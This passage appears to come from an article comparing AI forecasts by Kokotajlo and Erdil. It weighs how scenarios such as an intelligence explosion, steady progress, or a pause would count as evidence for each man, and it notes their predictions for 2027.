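| An explosion, with one company far ahead | Favours Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and supports Yudkowsky on concentration as well as speed |
| An explosion, with several companies close together | Favours Kokotajlo by the same odds, but supports Hanson on concentration |
| AI beats every expert through more chips and steady research, without an explosion | Kokotajlo is right about the date and Erdil about the mechanism |
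| No such AI | Favours Erdil by 1.6 to 1, and leaves a later explosion possible |
| A substantial pause | Nothing about either forecast |

If no such AI arrives, odds of 1.6 to 1 would move someone who began undecided between the two men only to about 62:38. That is not a refutation, though sceptics will be tempted to treat it as one. Erdil himself expects full automation eventually, with a median date of 2040.

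Both men also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo would presumably expect those things too, so if they happen, they will be little evidence for one man's view over the other's. The two differ on superintelligence, which only Kokotajlo expects in 2027.
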